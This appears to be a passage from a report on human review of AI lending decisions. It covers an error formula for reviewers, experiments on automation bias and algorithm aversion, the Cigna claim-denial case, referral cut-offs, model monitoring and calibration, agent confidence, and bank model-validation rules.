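Errors can survive or arise in two ways. The reviewer misses a share (1 − *d*) of the wrong recommendations, which leaves *e*(1 − *d*). The reviewer also spoils a share *f* of the right ones, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is the sum:

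**e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f**

The formula assumes a choice between two outcomes, such as approval and refusal, where changing a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. It also counts every error equally, although approving a bad loan and wrongly refusing an electrician harm different people in different ways.

In an illustrative example, the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 referred cases, so *e* is 10 per cent. Two reviewers each handle all 1,000 cases, and each overrides 100 recommendations.

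| | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 100) | Right recommendations overridden (of 900) | d | f | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Reviewer A | 80 | 20 | 80% | 2.2% | 40 |
| Reviewer B | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% | 180 |

Reviewer A misses 20 wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides 20 right ones, which leaves 40 errors. Reviewer B misses 90 and wrongly overrides 90, which leaves 180. Both have an override rate of 10 per cent, so they would look identical in a monthly report that gave only that rate. But the lender would make fewer errors by sending out the AI's recommendations unreviewed than by having reviewer B check them.

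Reviewer B overrides 10 per cent of both the wrong and the right recommendations, as if choosing files at random. B is not biased towards or against the machine, but because right recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones, B's overrides do much more harm than good.

Review reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means that more than half of the overrides must be corrections. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong (*e* = 0.1), a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, and Reviewer A is 36 times as likely.

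A reviewer who reduces total errors can start to increase them when the model improves, even if they work the same way as before. If the data science team cut the model's errors on these cases from 100 to 20 and reviewer A kept the same two rates, A would correct 16 errors and introduce about 22, raising the total from 20 to 26. This is one reason to refer cases on which the model is likely to be wrong, and to measure *d* and *f* again when the model changes.

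### What experiments have found about human review

Early experiments suggested that many people review more like B than like A. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 members of the public estimated whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Each participant judged 25 real cases, and some saw a computer's risk score beside each case. Those who saw the score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone. More confident participants tended to do worse. The score's influence in raising participants' estimates was 25.9 per cent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones.

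In a second experiment that year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked 732 people to predict whether borrowers from the online lender Lending Club would default, and 1,156 others to predict defendants' behaviour. Each person judged 40 cases under one of six arrangements. Most of the arrangements that included a risk score improved predictions, but none enabled participants to judge their own accuracy or the score's, or to rely on the score more when it performed better. The participants were online workers with little knowledge of lending or criminal justice, and Green and Chen caution against assuming that loan officers or judges behave the same way.

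*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the review that Wilson and colleagues cite against the phrase "human in the loop". It pooled 370 results from more than a hundred experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured differences in Hedges' g, a unit based on the standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

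On average, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone was better than the human alone, but beat both by 0.46 when the human was better. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns, with the same interface and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate at both tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

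Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the earlier review on a larger scale in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost all of them absent from the earlier review. They found the same overall pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but, in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

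In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor a division of labour between human and AI made a significant difference. In the 2026 data, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone, and a division of labour was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory because experiments that divide the labour may also differ in other ways. The newer analysis covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models such as the lender's scoring model.

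### Professionals choosing whom to hire and whom to fund

The experiment closest to the lender's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

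The applicants were real people from an earlier stage, in which 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of effort, and decided how much of a loan to pay back, as a test of trustworthiness. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict how an applicant would perform. A "generic" version included gender and nationality as inputs, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version left both out, which made it somewhat less accurate.

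Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned money based on how a chosen applicant had performed. One group of 460 people decided alone, a second group of 474 saw grades from the fair AI, and a third group of 477 saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

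But they did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and on average they earned no more with it than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and that people overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. A recommendation can evidently shift the balance of decisions between men and women without making individual decisions much more accurate.

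In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they were better than AI at assessing a case on its particulars. The experiment gave them little chance to show this, because the researchers had deliberately limited the AI to the characteristics that the professionals also saw. None of the professionals had extra information like the electrician's bank statements. The experiment tested whether people weigh the same six facts better than a model, and they did not. The lender's reviewers may do better where they have information that the model lacks.

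Field evidence is harder to interpret, but it also suggests that reviewers vary. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms that used a job test. Where managers appeared to make more exceptions to the test's recommendations, the average hire was worse. Many of these exceptions may have been mistakes, but managers with poor applicants to choose from might also make more exceptions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges often override AI recommendations and describes one study in which some judges outperformed the recommendations. An average across all reviewers could hide such differences between them.

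### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias may lead a reviewer either to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to follow a recommendation despite evidence against it in the file. This is partly rational, because checking a system that is nearly always right rarely finds an error, so people direct their attention elsewhere. A long run without consequences then encourages what psychologists call learned carelessness. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported that bank leaders were starting to worry about workers who miss the errors of models that are usually right.

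Measuring the bias requires a comparison with people who never saw the AI's answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) makes this comparison for court rulings against people who have not responded to a claim. For the cases the AI got wrong, it compares how many the assisted reviewers corrected with how many the unassisted reviewers got right. The differences were small, but assisted reviewers generally relied too much on the wrong recommendations.

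This is hard to reconcile with the aversion that Gaudeul and colleagues found, but the two failures have different effects in the formula. Automation bias lowers both *d* and *f*. In the extreme case, the reviewer approves everything, and the error rate after review equals the AI's own. Indiscriminate distrust raises *f*, which can push the error rate above the AI's. A lender that trains its reviewers only to be more sceptical may therefore end up with more errors than it would have without review.

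Time pressure makes it harder for reviewers to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. At an illustrative 20 minutes a file, the lender's 1,200 monthly referrals take 400 hours to review. Cutting the time to five minutes a file would reduce the total to 100 hours. A manager who made that cut might see the override rate stay at 10 per cent and conclude that review quality had not fallen, even though reviewers had moved from A's pattern towards B's.

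Fear of blame can push a reviewer in either direction. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a wrong recommendation stand if they doubt they can justify changing it. A Minneapolis Fed article about research on bail in Kentucky raises the possibility that a recommendation changes what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose. A reviewer who follows the AI and turns out to be wrong can blame the AI.

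Green and Chen report that after Kentucky required judges to use a risk tool in 2011, the tool recommended release without bail money for 90 per cent of defendants, yet the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, before falling back. One plausible reason is that a judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a detained defendant would have committed none. Similarly, a lender can trace a defaulted loan to the reviewer who approved it, but has no record that the electrician it turned down would have repaid. A risk score might strengthen the reviewer's caution, since it may draw attention to risk at the expense of other aims, as Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

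Loss of skill is the slowest of these problems to develop and the least well measured. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made 12 choices each, too few to show whether years of working beside an AI erode a person's judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues say their results don't settle the effect on learning or keeping skills either. The concern is still reasonable, because a reviewer who joins the lender after the model's launch may never have decided an ordinary application unaided, and so may have little independent experience to judge the model's recommendations by.

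### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Judging the case before seeing the recommendation has some of the most direct support. Of the six arrangements Green and Chen compared, it produced the best predictions for both loans and defendants. The others included showing the score alone, filling in the score as the default answer, and adding an explanation. Even when they judged the case first, participants remained poor judges of their own accuracy and the score's. The practice may also help reviewers keep their skill, because they make at least a provisional decision on every case unaided. It takes longer, though, and Sterz and colleagues note that people accept a system less when its design forces them to think for themselves first.

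Feedback has a weaker record than its popularity suggests. The professionals in Italy and Germany complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and biases. But Green and Chen found that telling participants the outcome of each case immediately was the only arrangement that did not reliably improve on having no score at all. Reviewers learn little from a single outcome, since even a sensible loan can default. They might learn more from a summary of several hundred decisions, but Green and Chen did not test that.

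The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The experiments suggest that reviewers have good grounds to override when the file contains relevant information the model did not use, and poor grounds when they only have a different impression of the same facts. Dividing the work between model and reviewer makes this distinction part of the job. At the lender, the model could weigh the payment history while the reviewer found out whether the bad quarter had an innocent explanation.

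Gaudeul and colleagues want reviewers to be able to justify their overrides so that others can check the overrides for bias. But the extra paperwork may discourage reviewers from overriding. Asking for a short reason in every case, as in the procedure above, should reduce this problem because following the recommendation then takes as much writing as overriding it. None of these studies tested that solution.

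*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses and look where it was likely to be wrong, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

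The participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on what makes jobs motivating to derive 12 considerations for designing the reviewer's screen. The workshops show what experts find tolerable and worthwhile, but they did not measure whether the designs help reviewers catch more mistakes, so a lender that adopts them still has to test this itself.

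### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Remedies for poor review can work only if the reviewer opens the file. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. It passed mismatches to doctors, who could sign off denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

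At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. The doctors had medical training and the formal authority to approve a claim, so they were better qualified than the lender's imaginary clerk. But they lacked epistemic access, because nobody can learn anything about a patient in that time. Their *d* and *f* must both have been close to zero, so their reviews would have left the system's error rate almost unchanged. The reported figures don't show what that error rate was, so most of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's rules.

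Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that matched codes for common, low-cost procedures and helped to pay doctors faster. It added that the reviews happened after treatment, so they denied nobody care. If Cigna is right about the technology, the case is still an example of people nominally reviewing software's decisions, though not AI's. The defence does not make the doctors' review any more substantial, and a patient whose claim is denied after treatment may still have to pay the bill.

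Patients filed a class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge considered only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and did not decide whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

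## How data scientists monitor the model and choose cases for review

Reviewers can correct only the recommendations that reach them. At the lender, the data science team largely determines which ones do, because it works out the scores at which the system refers a case. The team needs to monitor the model's results across all applications to tell which cases are worth reviewing.

### What the team monitors

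Nirujan and colleagues point out that when incoming data change, a model's performance may decline without any obvious failure, even while processor and memory use remain normal. The team therefore has to monitor the applicants, the recommendations and, eventually, the repayments.

Applicants' details give the earliest warning, because the lender has them on the day of the application. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the current mix of applicants with the mix in the training data:

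**index = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)**

The index is zero if nothing has changed, and by a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 count as stable. Suppose that self-employed applicants double from 5 to 10 per cent of the lender's applications. If the index is calculated with two groups, the self-employed and everyone else, it is only about 0.04, too low to set off an alert at 0.1. But the lender refers every self-employed applicant, so the reviewers get 500 more cases a month.

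The team also tracks the model's scores and recommendations. A sudden rise in refusals might mean that riskier people are applying, or that a data supplier has changed how it records income. The team can't tell from the count alone which has happened, or whether the refusals are right.

Repayments are better evidence, but they arrive months or years later. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a prototype credit model on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on loans from 2018. The default rate was 19.7 per cent in the training years, 23.1 per cent in 2017 and 15.8 per cent in 2018. Some of the fall in 2018 may not be real, because the data left out loans that borrowers were still repaying, and the newest loans had had the least time to finish.

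Once outcomes are known, the team can check calibration, or whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives 1,000 borrowers a 10 per cent chance of default, about 100 of them should default. To calculate the expected calibration error, the team sorts predictions into bands and averages the gap between the stated and observed rates. In Tiwari's test, the raw model's error was 0.286, an average gap of nearly 29 percentage points. This was probably in part because training gave extra weight to defaults, the rarer outcome. A correction fitted without the 2018 outcomes reduced the error to 0.059.

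A model can be well calibrated overall and still overestimate risk for one group while underestimating it for another. The team therefore needs to repeat these checks for groups such as self-employed applicants, and for any others that the compliance team specifies.

### How an acceptable average hides serious errors

In an illustrative month, the lender's model makes 250 wrong recommendations in 10,000, an error rate of 2.5 per cent. It is wrong for 60 of the 500 self-employed applicants, or 12 per cent, and for 2 per cent of the other 9,500. A monthly report with only the overall figure would not show that the electrician's risk of a wrong recommendation was six times that of most other applicants.

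Accuracy can be even less informative when one outcome is rare. A model that predicted repayment for every borrower in Tiwari's 2018 data would have been right 84 per cent of the time but missed every default.

Two versions of a model can also be equally accurate on average but treat the same person differently. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples. Their accuracy against human coding ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, but 24.3 per cent of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. When the same set-up was run five times, 5.4 per cent of the questions changed label at least once.

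In lending, a change in the model's label can change the decision. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes a credit experiment in which a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the policy threshold. Such a change would barely show in an average.

Referring cases for review can make average accuracy misleading. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although no labels had changed. Similarly, if the lender refers its hardest cases and reports accuracy only for the automated ones, the model will seem to have improved.

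### Deriving a referral rule

A review is worthwhile if correcting errors saves more than the reviewer's time and any new errors the reviewer introduces cost. Let *p* be the probability that a particular recommendation is wrong, *d* the probability that the reviewer corrects a wrong recommendation (the detection rate), and *L* the amount each correction saves. The expected saving from corrections is *pdL*.

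The recommendation is right with probability 1 − *p*. In that case the reviewer spoils it with probability *f*, the false override rate, at a cost of *K*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*fK*. If the review itself costs *c*, the lender should refer the case when:

**pdL − (1 − p)fK > c**

Solving for *p* gives the cut-off:

**p > (c + fK) ÷ (dL + fK)**

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* and *K* are both £1,000, *d* is 0.7, *f* is 0.02 and a review costs £20. The cut-off is £40 divided by £720, so the lender should pay for a review if the recommendation has more than about a 5.6 per cent chance of being wrong.

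The cut-off depends on the amounts at stake, and for a larger loan, with *L* and *K* at £5,000, it falls to about 3.3 per cent. The two costs can also differ. If the lender counts only its own losses, it will set a low value on correcting a refusal like the electrician's, and the cut-off will reflect that low value.

To estimate *p*, the data scientists need to know how often a careful reading of the whole file would lead to a different decision from the model's. This is not the same as the model's estimate of the chance of default. Lenders reasonably refuse many people who would probably have repaid, because one default can cost more than the interest on several good loans. Tiwari's system predicts default when the probability is 23 per cent or higher, and at that threshold about three in four borrowers would repay. A refusal there isn't wrong just because repayment was more likely. The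 data scientists could estimate *p* by having experienced reviewers decide a sample of files afresh and comparing their decisions with the model's recommendations at each score. The recommendations most open to doubt will often be those near the line between approval and refusal.

Reviewers don't always have to assess the whole case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a case to send to people when an AI has already assessed all of them. In a retrospective test using existing reviews, human assessments of three well-chosen aspects out of ten led to predictions as good as those from all ten. At the lender, a reviewer might need only the bank statements to settle a question about irregular income, which would reduce *c* and so justify more reviews.

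### Fitting the rule to the reviewers' time

The formula treats each case separately, but all cases take up the same reviewers' time. Suppose the lender has three reviewers, each with 100 hours a month for referrals. Their 300 hours allow 15 minutes for each of 1,200 cases. If model drift raises referrals to 1,800, they have only 10 minutes per case. If the number of self-employed applicants doubled, that would account for 500 of the 600 extra cases.

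With less time, reviewers will probably miss more. If *d* falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and the other values stay the same, the cut-off rises to £40 divided by £520, or about 7.7 per cent. If *c* is also reduced from £20 in proportion to the shorter, 10-minute review, the cut-off is about 6.4 per cent, which is still higher than before.

The table compares the two months, assuming that a tenth of the referred recommendations are wrong in each. All figures are illustrative.

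| | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Cases referred | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Cases decided without review | 8,800 | 8,200 |
| Minutes per referred case | 15 | 10 |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 84 | 90 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | about 22 | about 32 |
| Cut-off, with c at £20 | 5.6% | 7.7% |

In the second month, the reviewers handle 50% more cases but correct only six more errors, and they wrongly overturn about eleven more good recommendations. If each error costs £1,000, their work saves about £62,400 in the first month and £57,600 in the second, before subtracting wages, which are the same in both months. More human review has produced a worse result, even though the lender could truthfully report that humans were involved in more of its decisions.

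The cut-off and the detection rate also depend on each other. A lower cut-off sends more cases to review, which leaves reviewers less time for each and may reduce *d*. If *d* is lower, the cut-off should be higher. The data scientists therefore need to know how the reviewers perform at different workloads to set the cut-off properly.

The lender could instead keep reviews at 15 minutes and let cases wait. The extra 600 cases would then add 150 hours of work to the backlog every month. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best policy for such a queue. The policy refers a case only if the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the cost of review plus the cost of the extra delay for later cases, so the cut-off changes with the backlog. Their mathematical model assumes that reviewers are always right, however busy they are. Zhang, Rosewarne and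 colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, allow accuracy to change as a person's workload accumulates. In their experiments, this approach consistently outperformed existing methods that treat human performance as constant.

An earlier system accounted for both workload limits and the unequal costs of different errors. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested it on fraud detection, where it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 per cent. The nine analysts in each team were synthetic, so the result doesn't show how real analysts would cope.

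Changing the cut-off alters the reviewers' work and the number of people whose applications no human reads. If the lender's data scientists raise it from 5.6 to 7.7 per cent to reduce the reviewers' workload, every case between those figures becomes fully automated unless another rule refers it to a reviewer. The data science team should not make such a change alone, because it affects what the lender can promise its customers.

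### Where the rule fails

The formula does not catch wrong decisions when the estimated chance of error is low. Suppose the data scientists estimated a 3 per cent chance that the decision to refuse the electrician was wrong, based mostly on salaried applicants with similar scores. Under the formula, the refusal would have gone out automatically, and it reached a reviewer only because of the validators' separate rule.

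Comparing several versions of a model doesn't reliably expose such errors either. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups agreed with one another but disagreed with the human coders on 191 questions. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but the set-ups all used the same underlying model, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

Poor calibration causes a more systematic failure. If the true chance of error is twice the estimate, the lender will automate every case with an estimate between 2.8 and 5.6 per cent, all of which it would refer for review if the estimates were accurate.

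Correcting the estimates requires feedback, but the referral rule limits which cases provide it. Saketos and colleagues analyse a system that receives feedback on the AI's accuracy only when an expert reviews a case, and only after the case has been through the queue. If early results make a type of case look safer than it is, the system stops referring such cases and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. To prevent this, they use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy until enough reviews have come in, so that the system refers more of the types of case that have had few reviews.

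The lender could also send reviewers a random sample of the cases it would otherwise automate. In the illustrative month, 120 of the model's 250 errors are among the 1,200 referrals, and the other 130 are among the 8,800 automated cases. A random sample of 200 automated cases would contain about three errors. Reviewing the sample would take 50 hours, a sixth of the reviewers' time, but it would give the team evidence about cases the rule had classed as safe.

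Repayment data remain incomplete however long a lender waits, because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* why this distorts both training and testing. Accepted borrowers are the ones an earlier model scored as least risky, so testing a new model only on their loans overestimates how well it will perform on all applicants.

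Kozodoi and colleagues tested this with unusual data, a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random. Guessing the missing outcomes of refused applicants improved the model only modestly. Correcting the evaluation for those missing outcomes was more promising, and their results suggest that using the corrected evaluation to choose the acceptance rate could raise profit by about 8 per cent. Random approvals show directly whether applicants who would normally be refused repay their loans, but the lender has to accept some extra defaults, and some borrowers may end up with debts they can't repay.

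Good case reviewers can make this problem harder. Statistical corrections work best when the model's own data explain who received a loan. When a reviewer overrides the model because of other information, such as the electrician's purchase of tools, the data no longer fully explain the decision. Kozodoi and colleagues make the same point about manual changes to a model's recommendations. Data scientists can also use the reviewer's recorded reason to find out what the model's data left out.

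### What experiments show about selective referral

The best support for selective referral comes from an online fact-checking experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how often people classified statements correctly when they saw AI assessments of varying confidence. They used these measurements to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work, then tested all five. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy.

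In the most accurate arrangement, the AI handled the statements it was confident about and people handled the uncertain ones. This amounts to the referral rule when all errors are equally serious and reviews cost nothing, because a case goes to a person whenever the person is more likely than the AI to be right. Showing people the AI's assessment of the uncertain cases barely changed accuracy.

The best division also changes as models improve. The experiment used GPT-4o, but an August 2026 version of the paper estimates that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. A lender that replaces its model should therefore recalculate the cut-off, and may find that accuracy gives it less reason to refer cases at all.

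Calculations like these often assume that people judge a referred case as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with an AI that assessed three possible causes. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

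| Where the AI's prediction was likely to mislead | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, and the remaining difference from clinicians working alone was not statistically significant. But clinicians still missed significantly more needed treatments than they did alone. Some may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed in advance that it didn't mean that. The researchers also knew the correct answers when they chose which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would probably do worse.

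The mix of referred cases can also affect judgement. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed that common referral methods send people a disproportionate number of cases from the rarer class. In a set of chest X-rays, methods designed to refer about 10 per cent of all images referred between 38 and 48 per cent of those in the rarer class.

They then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants classified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62 per cent when nine in ten were. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when those were in the majority. This may be because people expect some variety, so after a long run of identical answers they doubt themselves and switch when they shouldn't. The evidence for this explanation is exploratory, and the participants were not experts.

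If the lender's rule referred mostly sound refusals, its reviewers might similarly start approving applicants just to break the run. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, but did not test whether this helps. Their results still make it unsafe to assume that values of *d* and *f* measured on a balanced set of practice files hold for real referrals.

### Generative and agentic systems

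The lender's scoring model produces a number that the team can compare with outcomes. Suppose the lender replaced it with an agent, a system built on a language model that reads bank statements, requests missing documents, uses other software and makes a recommendation. The team would first have to decide what to use as a measure of the agent's confidence.

This choice alone can greatly change the reviewers' workload. Yorke tested all eight set-ups with the same hypothetical rule, which flagged a label for review if the model's probability for it, as extracted by a fixed procedure, was below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of the labels, depending on the set-up, which would be 90 to 4,100 cases a month at the lender's volume. The lowest figure came from a set-up in which the model wrote out its reasoning first. The procedure may have read the probability before the model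 reached its final answer, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. It does show how an obscure technical detail could remove nearly all human review.

An agent's work also has many steps, and errors can build up. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues that ordinary calibration methods fail to capture this compounding uncertainty. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, states 95 per cent confidence at each, and is right 95 per cent of the time at each. If the errors are independent, only about 60 per cent of runs are free of error. Depending on how the errors cluster, the figure could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. A team can therefore check that the stated confidence is accurate at every step and still not know how far to trust the result.

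In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured confidence at checkpoints during real runs of up to 50 steps, using four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs. A lender would therefore need to check calibration at several stages, and ideally refer a case for review before the agent does something it can't undo, such as sending a refusal.

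Data scientists have alternatives to asking an agent for its confidence as it works. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared three kinds of signal across five models and four sets of tasks, including customer service for airlines and shops. The signals were the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, its assessment of the completed run, and the agreement between repeated attempts at the same task. Agreement was often the best predictor of success, but it requires running the agent several times. Self-assessment was usually the best of the options that need little extra computation. No kind of signal was reliable for every model and task.

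In lending, repeated runs of a system can agree even when its decisions are poor. Han found that, with real credit applications, an agentic system could give perfectly repeatable results after it could no longer tell applicants apart. If an agent refused every self-employed applicant on every run, a referral rule based on agreement would send none of those refusals to a reviewer.

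## How validators challenge a model independently

The lender's referral rule sends a case to a reviewer when the chance of a wrong recommendation exceeds 5.6 per cent. That cut-off depends on the data scientists' estimates, including a detection rate of 0.7. People who have spent a year on a model find it hard to doubt their own estimates, so the validation team questions those estimates for them.

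### Expertise, independence and standing

Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and organisational standing, and a validation can fail for lack of any one of them.

Validators need to know more than statistics. In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, says it expects them to understand the line of business that uses the model as well as the technique. A statistician who has never watched a loan reviewer work could check every equation behind the lender's 0.7 cut-off and still accept the figure without question.

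Independent validators take no part in building the model and have no stake in its approval. The lender's validators fall slightly short of this because they proposed the rule that refers all self-employed applicants. If they also judge whether the rule works, they are assessing their own idea. The lender can give that assessment to a colleague who was not involved. In future, the validators could describe a fault and leave the remedy to the model owner.

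A validator has standing when other people have to respond to the validator's findings. The PRA expects validators to have access to the board or its committees and incentives to report a model's limitations. Otherwise, the head of data science could file away a critical report and launch the model anyway.

### What US and UK regulators expect

US validators worked under guidance called SR 11-7 for 15 years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. Examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, the type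 of model the lender uses.

SR 26-2 is non-binding guidance for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, but the agencies expect banks to decide on suitable governance and controls for them.

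The UK principles are more demanding. They took effect in May 2024 for banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA expects these firms to assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and to give their boards any plans for fixing shortcomings. It applies the principles to models built with any technology and does not exclude generative AI.

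The PRA has also been applying its SS1/23 principles more widely, while US regulators have loosened theirs. *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* (Lagan) describes an April 2026 change that brought stress-testing models under the principles. In a letter to ministers the same month, Bank of England deputy governors Breeden and Woods (2026) said they intended to build on the principles that year and were keeping under review whether AI needs further guardrails.

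A nonbank consumer lender would fall outside both regimes, but it can still use their procedure, which is much the same in both countries.

### Whether independence needs a separate department

The US and UK differ more on organisational structure. US regulators give more weight to the rigour of a review than to the validators' place in the organisation, whereas the PRA expects firms covered by its principles to keep validators' reporting lines separate from those of developers and model owners.

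The main argument for a separate validation department is that validators will find it hard to delay a launch if the manager who promised the launch date also writes the appraisals that affect their pay and promotion. But staff in a separate department can be so far from the work that they complete a template without finding anything, and a small firm may not have enough people to form such a department. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025) covered 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa between July and September 2025. Among the small banks (balance sheets below €30 billion), 93 per cent had ten or fewer full-time validation staff.

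The survey also suggests that many models go a long time without independent review. The banks validated 39 per cent of their models every year and 35 per cent every two or three years. They validated the rest every five years, only once or not at all. Three-quarters of the banks assigned less than 5 per cent of their validation staff to AI models, but a third of the banks used no AI models. Deloitte, which advises banks on this work, relied on the banks' own accounts and did not measure how good the validations were.

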